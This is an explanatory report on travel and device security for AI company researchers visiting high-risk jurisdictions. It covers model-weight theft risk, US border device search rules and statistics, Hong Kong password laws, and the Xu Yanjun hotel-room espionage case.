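# Travel and Device Security for AI Staff Visiting High-Risk Jurisdictions

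## What a travelling AI researcher carries and who may want it

Travel security is the part of an organisation's security work that covers staff, devices and accounts outside the home country. Much of it concerns trips to high-risk jurisdictions, meaning countries or territories where an employer judges that the state may search, intercept or pressure its travelling staff. AI companies publish little about their own rules for such trips, so outsiders learn most of what they know about the practice from governments and universities, which publish much more.

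A researcher at an AI company who flies to a five-day conference with a work laptop and a phone brings four things that someone there might want: the data on her devices, live access to her company's systems, the knowledge in her head, and her own person, which a state can detain. It helps to consider these separately because a measure that protects one may do nothing for the others; for example, travelling with an empty laptop doesn't protect what she remembers.

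Stored data means files, cached email, chat histories, code, and photographs of whiteboards on a phone. If someone copies a drive and can read it, the company cannot recall the copy, but the researcher can leave nearly all of this data at home. For this reason, under the University of Exeter's *Cybersecurity & Travel Guidance*, staff travelling to high-risk countries borrow a laptop and phone, so that little university data is on the device if someone inspects or steals it.

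Live access is easier to overlook. A laptop with no work files may still hold a session token, a stored credential that keeps a user logged in without a new password or second factor, and the traveller's phone often supplies the second factor. An intruder can get whatever the account can reach, so the contents of the disk hardly matter. The company can cancel the login remotely, a remedy it lacks for copied files, but only after someone notices the intrusion.

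A researcher takes her knowledge on every trip, and no device setting can protect it. She can decline to talk about her work, and her employer can send someone who knows less. *Secure Innovation*, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's advice for technology start-ups, reminds companies that American export controls can cover "the intangible transfer of critical, technical knowledge". Explaining something at a whiteboard abroad may therefore need a licence, much as shipping hardware may.

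Her person matters mostly as leverage over the other three. An officer who detains her can ask for her password and wait until she would rather give it than miss her flight. States can also impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving the country. Chinese authorities barred two co-founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while they investigated its acquisition by Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Taiwanese article *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) describes Chinese exit rules, in force since 15 September 2026, that let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Both reports are about people from China's own technology industry, so they show that officials have and use this power, but not how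 likely a visiting foreign researcher is to face it.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own servers without the maker's cloud, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, settings and results that make training cheaper or models better. Examples include the mix of training data, a change to the architecture that saves a tenth of the computing, and a list of approaches the team tried and abandoned.

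For travel the great difference between them is size. Companies that keep their weights closed seldom say how large the files are, so the example has to come from an open model. Mistral, a French company, gives 1.05 trillion parameters (the learned numbers) for Mistral Large 4, which went into public preview on 6 October 2026. Later that month Mistral released the weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal this particular file, but it shows the scale. The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, that makes 2.1 terabytes (TB). At one byte it makes 1.05 TB. Engineers can round the numbers more coarsely still, at some cost in quality:

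| Bits per parameter | Calculated size | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | – |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | over 1 TB |
| 4 | 0.53 TB | about 610 GB |
| 2 | 0.26 TB | about 298 to 378 GB |
| 1 | 0.13 TB | 233 GB |

The published sizes come from Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) and Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. They are larger than the calculated sizes for the coarsest formats, presumably because these formats store scaling factors alongside the numbers and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Lautier adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much the strongest compression reduces quality.

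A thief would need the whole Mistral Large 4 file because the model uses different parts of it for different tasks, as Spider's Web points out. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them at a time, about 52 billion parameters (5% of the total) for any one piece of text.

A laptop cannot run a file like that. Lautier gives 128 GB as the memory limit of Apple's MacBook Pro M5 Max, about a fifth of what the 4-bit version takes up. A laptop with a 2 TB drive could store the one-byte version, but a researcher has little reason to carry a file that her machine cannot use. She works on the model through a connection to servers at home, so her laptop is more likely to provide access to the weights than to contain them.

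Transfer times support the same conclusion. At one byte per parameter, the file is 8.4 trillion bits and would take about 23 hours to send over a hotel connection of 100 megabits per second, and someone might well notice the traffic. An intruder with a stolen login doesn't need the hotel connection and could copy the file between two data centres in 14 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, provided that the account can read the file and the company does not limit how fast data may leave. Many researchers presumably have accounts that can't read raw weights, so their logins would not by themselves allow an intruder to make this copy.

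The argument holds only for the largest models. A model of 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary laptop and runs on a good one. Companies also build models of this size for experiments and cheap products, and a developer might have one on her machine without thinking of it as a secret. Even with a large model, a thief doesn't need a data centre to profit from it. Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens (word fragments) per second. The team must have used one of the compressed copies, because the official 4-bit version would not fit.

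Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than weights. A complete training recipe written out in twenty pages of about 3,000 characters each would take up 60 kilobytes, some 17 million times less than the one-byte weights, and would fit in a single message. Its gist could be passed on in a conversation. Monitoring for large transfers gives a company a fair chance of noticing a terabyte on its way out, but it won't catch text this short.

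Fragments of a recipe are also useful, whereas fragments of a weight file mostly are not. A competitor who learns over dinner that an approach failed after three months of work has saved himself three months. To use a recipe, he still needs chips, data and a capable team, while stolen weights work as soon as somebody loads them on suitable hardware. On a trip, the main concern for weights is therefore the researcher's live access. For algorithmic secrets, the concern extends to everything she brings, including her notes and memory, so locking down every login removes only part of the risk.

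### Who may want them

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center names three groups that target emerging technology: state actors who want to steal it, competitors seeking a commercial advantage, and criminals seeking profit. Travellers also encounter border police, who may have no interest in AI. They look for contraband, immigration offences or banned material, and may inspect a researcher's laptop as they might any traveller's. Whether anything they copy reaches an intelligence service depends on the country, and the traveller cannot find out.

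Common thieves, who want the hardware, probably account for most of the laptops that disappear abroad. The loss becomes serious if the device is unlocked or badly protected, or if the thief sells it to someone who takes an interest in whose it was. Competitors have more specific targets, and in practice they can be hard to distinguish from states. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, some thieves want to speed up their own technological development, while others want to gain a military advantage or repress their own people. A state that steals to advance its technology will presumably pass the results to its companies.

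The claim that states want AI secrets in particular is much easier to believe than any particular estimate of how strong their interest is. *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), quotes Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, on "a sharp rise in aggressive attempts by other states to steal competitive advantage". (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) McCallum named artificial intelligence among the technologies where the contest is most acute, but he gave no figures there. Security services also have an obvious reason to want companies to take security seriously, and because they rarely publish their cases, outsiders cannot check how sharp the rise is.

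Location changes what an adversary can do. The American centre writes that hostile actors "can operate more easily overseas than in the U.S.", and NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* makes the same point about state-backed actors outside the UK. A foreign service that wants something from a researcher in San Francisco has to break in remotely or run agents where the FBI operates, and either can end in arrests or a diplomatic row. Once she lands on its territory, local law backs the service. It can question her at the airport, and it can ask the hotel for a key to her room and the phone company for her traffic, which they may not be free to refuse.

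*Secure Innovation* gives two examples of such laws. One is China's National Intelligence Law, which allows the country's intelligence agencies to compel individuals and organisations to support and cooperate with their work. That work can cover any information relevant to China's national interests, including technological and economic ones. Under the American interpretation of the law, those compelled cannot refuse to provide access, information or support. A visitor's Chinese host, hotel or business partner may therefore have to answer questions about her, so their goodwill offers only limited protection.

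Russia's System of Operative Search Measures (SORM) requires every communication service provider in the country to install equipment that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) covertly monitor communications into, within and out of Russia. The FSB can also compel people and organisations to hand over data stored in Russia, and can forbid them to tell the data's owner. A visitor's calls and messages therefore pass through networks built for interception even before anyone takes an interest in her, and if a Russian company hands over her employer's data, her employer may never find out.

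This is one government's account of two rivals' laws, from a web page the agency has since archived. It describes what officials may do but gives no figures on how often they do it to visiting engineers. An employer can still reasonably plan for these powers, because in most cases it could not find out whether anyone had used them.

### How a place comes to be called high-risk

There is no single official list of high-risk countries. Employers make their own lists, which differ even between British universities that read much the same advice. The University of Exeter classes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as high-risk and cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The University of Bath's *Keeping information safe when travelling on business to high-risk destinations* names Saudi Arabia, China and Russia, and says the list changes. Bath's guidance separately lists Iran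 and North Korea, with Cuba, Sudan and Syria, as destinations to which American rules restrict travel with encrypted devices.

Exeter's list is based on the risk of device inspection, seizure and monitoring. Bath's is based on where cyber security risks are known to be higher, and Bath treats embargoes separately. Other employers may also consider physical safety or consular advice. Two lists can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and a country's absence from one of them is weak evidence that a laptop is safe there. Whether a country is listed depends more on the employer's guess about whether the state would use search or decryption powers to obtain secrets from staff than on whether it has those powers. Exeter reminds its staff that certain UK authorities can also lawfully make them decrypt their devices.

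That guess depends on who is travelling. The University of Bath warns that foreign academics are likely to be of interest abroad, especially if they work in sensitive areas such as artificial intelligence. It gives extra advice for "persons of interest", high-profile travellers who may have a lot of useful information, which it says most staff can ignore. A researcher with access to a frontier model's weights seems to belong in that group, while an accountant on the same trip probably does not. Lists by country also miss some risky trips. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns about travel to third countries where hostile actors can operate easily, so a meeting in a friendly capital may carry some of the risk of a meeting in an unfriendly one.

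Whether a destination is "high-risk" depends on the relation between the traveller's employer and the state being visited. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the Chinese government reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 against travel to the United States, out of concern about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. It has since begun to require some AI staff to get approval before any trip abroad. American employers worry about much the same things when their researchers fly to China. An AI company in Shanghai could apply most of the same precautions to a conference in San Francisco.

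Anyone who wants what the researcher carries has four main ways to get it. Officers can search her devices at the border. Someone can copy or tamper with a laptop or phone she leaves in a hotel room. Whoever runs or watches the networks she uses can try to intercept her traffic and capture her logins. Someone can also approach her directly, as a friendly colleague or an official with questions.

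## Device searches at borders

Border officers can ask travelers for their laptops and usually have the legal authority to do so. The best-documented case is the United States, where Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects people and goods at ports of entry, publishes its rules and some of its statistics. Many AI researchers live in the United States on visas and cross this border whenever they return from a trip abroad.

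### How a US search proceeds

CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), Directive 3340-049B, sets the rules for device searches and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anything that can hold data, from laptops and phones to SIM cards and smart watches. The rules apply on departure as well as arrival, which fewer travellers realise, according to the National Law Review's *CBP Electronic Device Searches at the Border* (2026).

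Every traveller entering the United States first shows her documents to an officer at primary inspection. Officers send about 3% of travellers to secondary inspection for more questions, according to *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies by the law firm Steptoe. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gives four reasons for picking someone for a device search: incomplete documents or the wrong visa, an earlier violation, a name that matches a person of interest in a database, and random selection. Officers don't have to tell the traveller which reason applied.

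Before starting a search, the officer should tell the traveler its purpose and the authority for it, although a supervisor can let the officer skip this if explaining would harm national security or an investigation. The officer then disconnects the device from the network or asks the traveler to do so, for example by switching on airplane mode. Officers may examine only what is on the device and may not intentionally use it to reach data that exists only on a remote server.

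In a basic search, a CBP officer looks through the device's contents by hand. The officer needs no suspicion to do this, and can note in CBP's records anything relevant to immigration, customs or other law enforcement. The officer should normally let the traveler stay nearby, but the traveler has no right to watch the screen.

In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to the device to copy or analyse its contents. The officer needs either reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a violation of a law CBP enforces, or a "national security concern". A supervisor at Grade 14 or above, a fairly senior civil service rank, must approve the search. If the officer relies on the national security concern alone, a more senior official, such as the director of field operations, must agree beforehand, though in compelling circumstances the officer can notify that official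 afterwards.

CBP's directive does not define a national security concern, and Steptoe notes that the new version drops the old one's illustrative factors. This matters for people who work on frontier AI because governments increasingly treat the technology as a security matter. CBP also says its searches help detect export-controlled information and the "transnational theft of proprietary information." An officer who finds training code on the laptop of a researcher who has just changed employers might think the code was stolen.

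The distinction between the two kinds of search also protects travelers less than it seems to. Under the directive, using equipment only to gain access to a device's contents, for instance by bypassing a password or overcoming encryption, does not turn a basic search into an advanced one. An officer could use a tool to unlock a traveler's phone and then scroll through the messages by hand, without needing any grounds for suspicion.

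The officer usually asks for the passcode. CBP maintains that travellers must present their devices in a condition that allows inspection. Officers may keep a passcode for as long as the search requires, but they should not enter it into CBP's systems, and they must destroy their record of it afterwards.

If the officer cannot access the device or has not finished searching it, he can detain it and let the traveller go on without it. Detention is normally limited to five days. A port director can extend it, and beyond fifteen days more senior officials can renew it for up to seven days at a time, with no limit on the total. The traveller should receive a custody receipt, Form 6051D.

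CBP must delete its copies of a device's data within 21 days of the end of the search unless it has grounds to keep them. It can keep copies of files if it has probable cause to believe they contain contraband or evidence of a violation. Even without probable cause, it can keep information relating to immigration, customs and other enforcement matters.

Those limits apply to CBP, but CBP may pass the data to other agencies. Officers don't need any suspicion to send a locked device to another agency for technical help. A federal agency that helps may keep copies if it has its own legal authority to do so, for example because the information relates to national security. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the US immigration enforcement agency, follows its own policy once it receives a device.

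### Local data and business secrets

The rule against reaching remote data should protect model weights on a company's servers, even if the laptop could log in to them. It protects algorithmic secrets much less, because mail programs, chat apps and file-synchronising tools keep copies on the device for offline use, and those copies count as local. Mondaq's *International Travel And Work Devices* warns employers that officers may therefore see downloaded and cached information. A researcher who never saved a file to her laptop may believe it holds nothing sensitive, even though her mail program stores two years of discussion about training runs.

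An advanced search may copy session tokens along with everything else. CBP's rules would not let an officer use them to enter the company's systems, but the company can't check who else receives the copy. It should therefore cancel the logins on any device that has been out of the traveller's sight.

CBP gives trade secrets less protection than attorney-client communications. If a traveller says that attorney-client privilege covers certain files, the officer must contact CBP's lawyers before searching them, and a separate filter team usually separates out the privileged material. An officer must protect any business information he finds from unauthorised disclosure, but he can read it without asking anyone first.

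This should keep a careless officer from leaking a training recipe to a competitor. But the US government can still read the recipe, and CBP can share what it lawfully retains with other law enforcement agencies, including foreign ones. An American company may not mind this much, but a Chinese or French company has more reason to, which is presumably why Steptoe wrote its guide for Chinese clients.

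A traveller also has little recourse if an officer ignores these rules, because the directive is an internal policy that gives her no rights. Her rights come from the Constitution, and American courts disagree about what it requires. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. On 17 September 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, refused to extend that rule to the border. One judge agreed with the result but objected to the conclusion that officers need no suspicion, according to *Reported* (2025), the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's running record of US policy changes.

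Seven appeals courts now allow warrantless phone searches at the border, while two, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits, require a warrant in at least some circumstances. The Ninth covers California, where many AI companies have their offices. Since CBP applies the rules of the place where a search begins, a researcher may have somewhat more protection in San Francisco than in New York. *Anibowei v. Blanche Petition for Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to decide whether border agents need a warrant. Officers have searched the phone of the petitioner, immigration attorney George Anibowei, at least five times. Companies shouldn't set their travel rules on the assumption that he will win.

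### What refusal costs a citizen and a visa holder

CBP cannot refuse entry to a US citizen who declines to unlock her phone, but it may delay her for hours and keep the phone for days or weeks.

The officer who asks to search a visa holder's device also decides whether to admit her. Steptoe lists denial of entry among the possible consequences of refusing, and Mondaq adds that a refusal can raise questions about the purpose of her trip. A researcher who lives in San Francisco on a work visa could lose her job and her home over the contents of a company laptop. Permanent residents generally have a firmer right to return than visa holders, but they should also get legal advice before they fly.

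When an employer tells all its staff to refuse device searches, foreign researchers bear most of the risk of protecting the company's data, and they may feel unable to object to the policy.

### How often officers search

CBP's counts have risen every year since 2023. Its fiscal year runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | All searches | Advanced searches | Share involving non-citizens |
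|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41,767 | about 4,000 (9.6%) | 79.3% |
| 2024 | 47,047 | 4,322 (9.2%) | 77.6% |
| 2025 | 55,318 | 4,396 (7.9%) | 75.4% |
| 2026, first nine months | 52,080 | 4,564 (8.8%) | not published |

The totals up to 2025 and the shares of non-citizens come from Steptoe. The 2026 figures come from UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%*, which relays reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC and gives a 2025 total of 55,424, negligibly different from Steptoe's. Officers searched 39,251 devices in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, so the increase over the same period in fiscal 2026 is about 33%. By June 2026, they had carried out more advanced searches than in all of fiscal 2025. If the last quarter matched the average of the first three, the total for fiscal 2026 would be about 69,000.

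These are still small numbers beside the 419 million travellers CBP processed in fiscal 2025. The 55,318 searches amount to 0.013%, or about one for every 7,600 entries. For advanced searches alone, the rate is about one in 95,000. CBP often quotes the overall rate, rounded to 0.01%, which is correct as an average.

The overall search rate is a poor estimate of a foreign AI researcher's chance of being searched. The 419 million entries cover all ports, including land crossings, so someone who drives over from Mexico to work every day adds a couple of hundred entries a year and probably soon becomes familiar to the officers. Non-citizens account for three quarters of the searches. If they made up half of all entries (an assumption for illustration), about one in 5,000 of their entries would involve a search, compared with about one in 15,000 for citizens.

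Officers also choose whom to search, and a researcher may stand out in ways that a tourist doesn't. Steptoe warns that travel to countries the United States regards as problematic can attract scrutiny. It cites a count of 1,147 searches of Chinese nationals' devices in 2019, up 66% in a year. It also cites an Associated Press report from April 2026 that China had told travellers to avoid Seattle's airport after US officials denied entry to 20 scholars. About one in 230 travellers in secondary inspection would have a device searched, assuming that all device searches take place there and that each involves a different person.

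These figures don't give the search rate for a machine-learning engineer on a work visa, because CBP publishes no breakdown by occupation. Mondaq notes that CBP has also published no figures showing that officers search work-visa holders more often. CBP would not tell CBC how many of the 2026 searches took place at airports and how many at land crossings. Steptoe suggests that companies consider routing staff through airports with less reported scrutiny, but the benefit is doubtful because the only evidence it has is press reports and anecdotes.

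A company can still estimate how much the uncertainty in search rates matters. Suppose 50 researchers each enter the United States six times a year, or 300 entries in total. At the average rate, the company should expect one search in about 25 years. If its staff face twenty times the average rate, it should expect 0.8 searches a year, with a 55% chance of at least one. The multiplier of twenty is made up, but even at that rate the chance of a search on any single trip is only about 0.3%. The company needs a procedure for searches even though an individual traveller has little reason to worry about them.

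### What the inspector general found

On 28 September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit of CBP's device searches. According to Bureaucracy Times' *CBP Border Device Searches and the Tally Nobody Kept* (2026), the auditors found that 12 of the 40 search records they reviewed lacked information the rules require. Four did not record that the traveller had received the written notice. Three did not document the outcome of a detention, and one lacked the approval for holding a device longer than five days. The record of an advanced search at San Ysidro, on the Mexican border, cited only "national security concerns" with no supporting facts.

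CBP accepted the recommendations but disputed the findings, which it called "extremely misleading". By its own count, only one of the 40 records fell short. It argued that the written notice is recommended rather than required, and that officers may keep sensitive facts about a security concern in other systems. It also objected that 40 records chosen by the auditors' judgement can't represent some 47,000 searches. That objection is right, so the audit doesn't show that 30% of searches break the rules. The records also seem to date from fiscal 2024, before the current directive. But the problem is not new. DHS OIG (2021), an earlier audit by the same watchdog, found difficulties much like those the watchdog had first reported in 2018.

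More important for an AI company, the auditors could not answer Congress's questions about how often CBP retained, copied or shared information from devices, and how often it passed information to other federal agencies. CBP did not track either number and told the auditors that it lacked the resources to do so. It used to count the devices it referred to other agencies, 193 in fiscal 2019, but later stopped. A company therefore has little chance of finding out whether CBP copied or shared information from a researcher's laptop.

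Wilmer Chavarria, a school superintendent from Vermont, filed a complaint in December 2025 about a device search at Houston's airport. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, he alleges that agents pressed him to hand over his devices and passwords. He was worried about confidential student data, and they assured him that they would leave it alone. They then searched the devices out of his sight, so he doesn't know what they viewed or copied. No court has yet tested these allegations. In fiscal 2024, officers detained 2,316 devices, about one in twenty of those they searched, and the owners presumably don't know what was viewed or copied either. A company should assume that officers have copied any device they took away.

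### Hong Kong's password rules

On 23 March 2026, Hong Kong's police gained the power to demand passwords in national security cases. The power is for criminal investigations, not routine border inspections, but police can use it anywhere in the territory, including the airport.

Under the new rules, which the government explained to legislators in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), police can require a suspect to unlock a device. They can also require this of anyone they reasonably believe owns, possesses or controls the device, has permission to use it, has used it, or knows the password. A visiting researcher's colleague, or a member of the IT staff in the company's Hong Kong office, could therefore have to unlock the researcher's laptop without being under suspicion.

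Someone who refuses to give a password without a reasonable excuse faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to HK$100,000 (about US$13,000). Giving false or misleading information carries a maximum of three years and HK$500,000. Nobody can refuse on the ground that the contents might incriminate them. Prosecutors generally can't use the fact that someone gave the password as evidence against them, but can use what police find with it. The paper does not list what counts as a reasonable excuse, so it would be unwise to rely on a confidentiality clause in an employment contract.

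Hong Kong's police may search the contents of a device and anything "accessible by means of the equipment". They can follow its connections to the company's servers if they reasonably believe the evidence they want is there, whereas CBP officers have to disconnect a device before they search it. An empty laptop that can still log in to those servers therefore protects much less in Hong Kong than in San Francisco.

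Governments have argued over how widely this applies. On 26 March, the US consulate warned Americans that refusing to give police a password was now a crime in Hong Kong, and that the change applied to everyone there, including people "just transiting" the airport (U.S. State Department, *Security Alert*, 2026). The alert's opening summary did not mention that the offence applies to refusals in national security investigations. The State Department's country page for Hong Kong does mention this, and it repeats the point about transit passengers. China's top diplomat in the city protested to the American consul general the next day, according to Arab News' *China protests US alert over security rules change in Hong Kong*.

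The Hong Kong government replied in *Govt rejects biased smear* (2026) that police need reasonable grounds to suspect that a device contains evidence of a national security offence. It said that officers cannot stop people at random and demand their phones, and cannot compel anyone to give a password without a magistrate's warrant.

That last assurance is overstated. According to the paper for legislators, police could already search a device without a warrant when getting one was not reasonably practicable, and the new power to demand passwords applies to those searches. The South China Morning Post's *Withholding device passwords punishable under tightened national security rules* reports that officers with a warrant can demand passwords, as can officers above the rank of assistant commissioner. The Hong Kong government (2026) itself wrote in a June letter to *The Japan Times* that police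 must apply for a warrant "except in circumstances of emergency".

Some press coverage overstated the power. Singh (2026), in *Visiting Hong Kong?*, told Indian travellers that police could demand passwords on the spot without a judge's involvement, but that is the exception. The consulate was right about transit passengers, since the paper contains no exemption for them. The government was right that police need grounds connected with national security and, normally, a warrant. A researcher changing planes in Hong Kong is unlikely to face such a demand, but if she does, she cannot simply refuse without breaking the law, and her employer shouldn't tell her to refuse.

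### Mainland China, Britain and Australia

On the mainland, the Ministry of State Security's procedural rules for device inspections have been in force since 1 July 2024. They implement the revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023, which lets state security officers inspect the electronic devices of people and organisations concerned in their counter-espionage work. Officers normally need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above and must present a written inspection notice. In an emergency they still need that approval, but can inspect a device on the spot after showing their identification. No court takes part in either case.

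When rumours spread in 2024 that officers would check the phones of everyone entering China, the ministry denied it, saying that inspections concerned people and organisations connected with counter-espionage work, not ordinary travellers. The denial is plausible, since checking every phone would take enormous effort for little return. But the ministry may not regard a researcher from a frontier AI company as an ordinary traveller. The 2023 law also widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, which is broad enough to include much technical work. A company should have a Chinese lawyer check the current rules before it briefs its staff.

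Countries other than China can also compel people to unlock their devices. In its paper for legislators, Hong Kong's government cites Part III of Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 and section 3LA of Australia's Crimes Act 1914 as similar laws. The comparison is reasonable for police investigations, although the offences and safeguards differ. Britain goes further at its ports, where officers can question travellers and examine their devices without suspicion under counter-terrorism legislation of 2000 and a 2019 law aimed at hostile activity by foreign states. A traveller who wilfully refuses to cooperate commits an offence. Australian border officers can also examine and hold devices, but a magistrate must issue any order under section 3LA to unlock one. A traveller can therefore commit a crime at Heathrow by refusing a request that an American citizen could refuse in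 San Francisco and lose only her phone.

### When an officer asks a traveller to unlock

A company can't give all its staff the same instruction, because the law varies by country and the consequences of refusing a search depend on the traveller's nationality. Before the trip, the traveller should know whether refusal is a crime where she is going and how it could affect her immigration status. She also needs the number of someone at the company who will answer at any hour. Both Steptoe and Mondaq advise employers to set up such a contact.

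If it is unclear whether a US border officer is requesting or ordering a device search, Steptoe recommends that the traveler politely ask. She can say that the device belongs to her employer and contains confidential business information, and point out any legally privileged material, which at least triggers the relevant CBP procedures. If she agrees to unlock the device, she should type the passcode herself, so that the officer has less reason to write it down. If the officer keeps the device, she should ask for a supervisor and for Form 6051D. She can also ask to call a lawyer, though the officer may refuse.

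Shutting devices down before reaching the border also helps, because a phone that is off is harder to break into than one that is locked but still on. This is ordinary good practice and doesn't conceal anything.

Trying to trick officers is much more dangerous than declining to unlock a device. Steptoe advises against "hidden volumes", which show different data depending on which password someone enters, because officers may treat them as a false statement or as obstruction, and either can be a serious federal crime. When officers at Atlanta's airport asked to search Samuel Turnick's phone, he gave them a passcode that wiped it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report, prosecutors charged him with felony obstruction in one of the first known cases of its kind. As a US citizen, he could have declined to unlock the phone and still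 entered the country.

If the security team at home remotely wipes a laptop while officers are holding it, prosecutors might see that as destroying evidence. In the United States, it is safer to cancel the laptop's logins on the company's own servers, because CBP has no claim to data that exist only there. Cancelling the logins also removes most of the danger to the weights. In Hong Kong, where a search can extend to those servers, the team should talk to a local lawyer before cutting off access that police have asked for.

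Afterwards, the traveller should report the search at once, even if it lasted two minutes and seemed routine. She shouldn't reconnect the device to company systems until someone has examined or replaced it. She will report more readily if the company has already promised in writing that it won't punish anyone for unlocking a device when an officer asks.

A company with very valuable secrets may hesitate to make that promise. Refusing to unlock a device sometimes protects its contents, and a citizen with a well-encrypted laptop may only lose it for a few weeks. But she can't count on that, because officers can detain the device and send it to specialists. A visa holder who refuses may be sent out of the country, and in Hong Kong or Britain refusing may be a crime. Lying to officers or wiping a phone can lead to prosecution almost anywhere, and it gives an officer who picked the traveler at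 random a reason to search more thoroughly.

The company decides before the trip what a researcher carries and what her accounts can access. Her laptop should not hold any secret worth risking arrest to protect. The company can then simply instruct her to stay calm, tell the truth or say nothing, not resist physically, and surrender the device if necessary.

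## Hotel-room intrusion and tampering with unattended devices

A traveller usually knows when border officers have searched her laptop, but she and her employer may never find out if somebody searches it in her hotel room while she is out.

An intruder who has an hour alone with a device can steal it, but the owner will notice. He can instead copy a laptop's drive and leave the laptop where it was, or connect a phone to extraction equipment that tries to read its contents without the passcode. He can also carry out an evil maid attack, which means secretly tampering with an unattended device so that it later leaks data or passwords. The name refers to a malicious hotel cleaner with a key. For an AI company, a copied drive exposes the files stored on it, while tampering can also capture the researcher's next login and give the intruder the live access that comes with it.

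### The prosecution of Xu Yanjun

The best public evidence that intelligence officers enter hotel rooms for this purpose probably comes from a criminal trial in Cincinnati. The defendant, Xu Yanjun, joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024), the federal appeals court opinion upholding his conviction, describes his methods. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited aviation experts from foreign companies to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. Local engineers told Xu beforehand which technology they wanted, met the visitors during the trip, and afterwards judged what was worth following up.

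According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, which draws on court documents and trial testimony, Xu and other officers hacked or copied visitors' computers in hotel rooms while the ministry took the visitors to dinner. The dinner kept them out of their rooms for a predictable length of time, and few guests would bring a laptop. The department did not say how many computers the officers copied or whether the drives were encrypted.

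The best-documented target is David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in composite fan blades. In March 2017 a man who claimed to run the international office of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics contacted him on LinkedIn and invited him to speak. Zheng, who was going to China to see his family, agreed. He told the organiser he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled training documents to his personal computer without permission. In China he met Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association, and Zheng went home with $3,500.

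The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu then showed a growing interest in Zheng's work laptop. In February 2018 he asked for a copy of its file directory, which would have shown him what else to ask for. When Zheng said GE was sending him to Europe, Xu asked him to copy the files to a portable drive and then bring the laptop. Prosecutors believed the drive was a backup in case Xu couldn't get into the computer. When Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, he had blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in cash.

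On 5 November 2021, a jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later. The judge put the intended loss to GE at about $50 million, on the cautious assumption that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's business for one year. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024 and, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024), rejected Xu's arguments again in an amended opinion that August.

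The verdict doesn't by itself prove the hotel-room searches. As the Sixth Circuit explained, jurors in a conspiracy case must agree that a conspiracy existed and that someone acted to advance it, but they need not agree on which acts took place. The evidence about hotel rooms is still much better than rumour, because prosecutors presented their case in open court, where the defence could challenge it. It covers one provincial branch of one service, and one industry in which China badly wanted to catch up. An AI company can reasonably assume that its industry now attracts similar interest, but it can't infer from this case how many hotel rooms officers enter.

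Xu's operation against a French aircraft engine manufacturer looks more like an evil maid attack. In 2013 he directed an insider at the company's facility in China to plant malware on the work laptop of a French employee who often travelled there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the aim was to get into the company's network in France. Xu later gave instructions to destroy the malware. The insider was a colleague, so locking the laptop in a hotel room would have made no difference.

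### Hotel rooms and safes

The US and British governments commonly advise travelers to keep work devices with them in high-risk countries and not to rely on the hotel safe, but they rarely cite cases. The Xu trial supports the advice not to leave devices in the room. Published cases of officers opening safes are harder to find, and the warning about safes seems to rest mainly on common sense. Guests forget their codes, so hotel staff need a way to open every safe. In China, hotels may also have to help intelligence agencies on request.

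A hotel safe stops an opportunist who finds the room door open. A traveller who has to leave a laptop behind may as well lock it in the safe, provided she still treats it as having been left unattended.

### What encryption does for a Windows laptop

An intruder could copy a laptop's drive while the traveller is at dinner. At 500 megabytes per second, a plausible speed, a 512-gigabyte drive takes about 17 minutes. If the laptop uses full-disk encryption, the copy is unreadable without the key, but the intruder might keep it in case the key turns up later, for example on a recovery sheet in the traveller's luggage.

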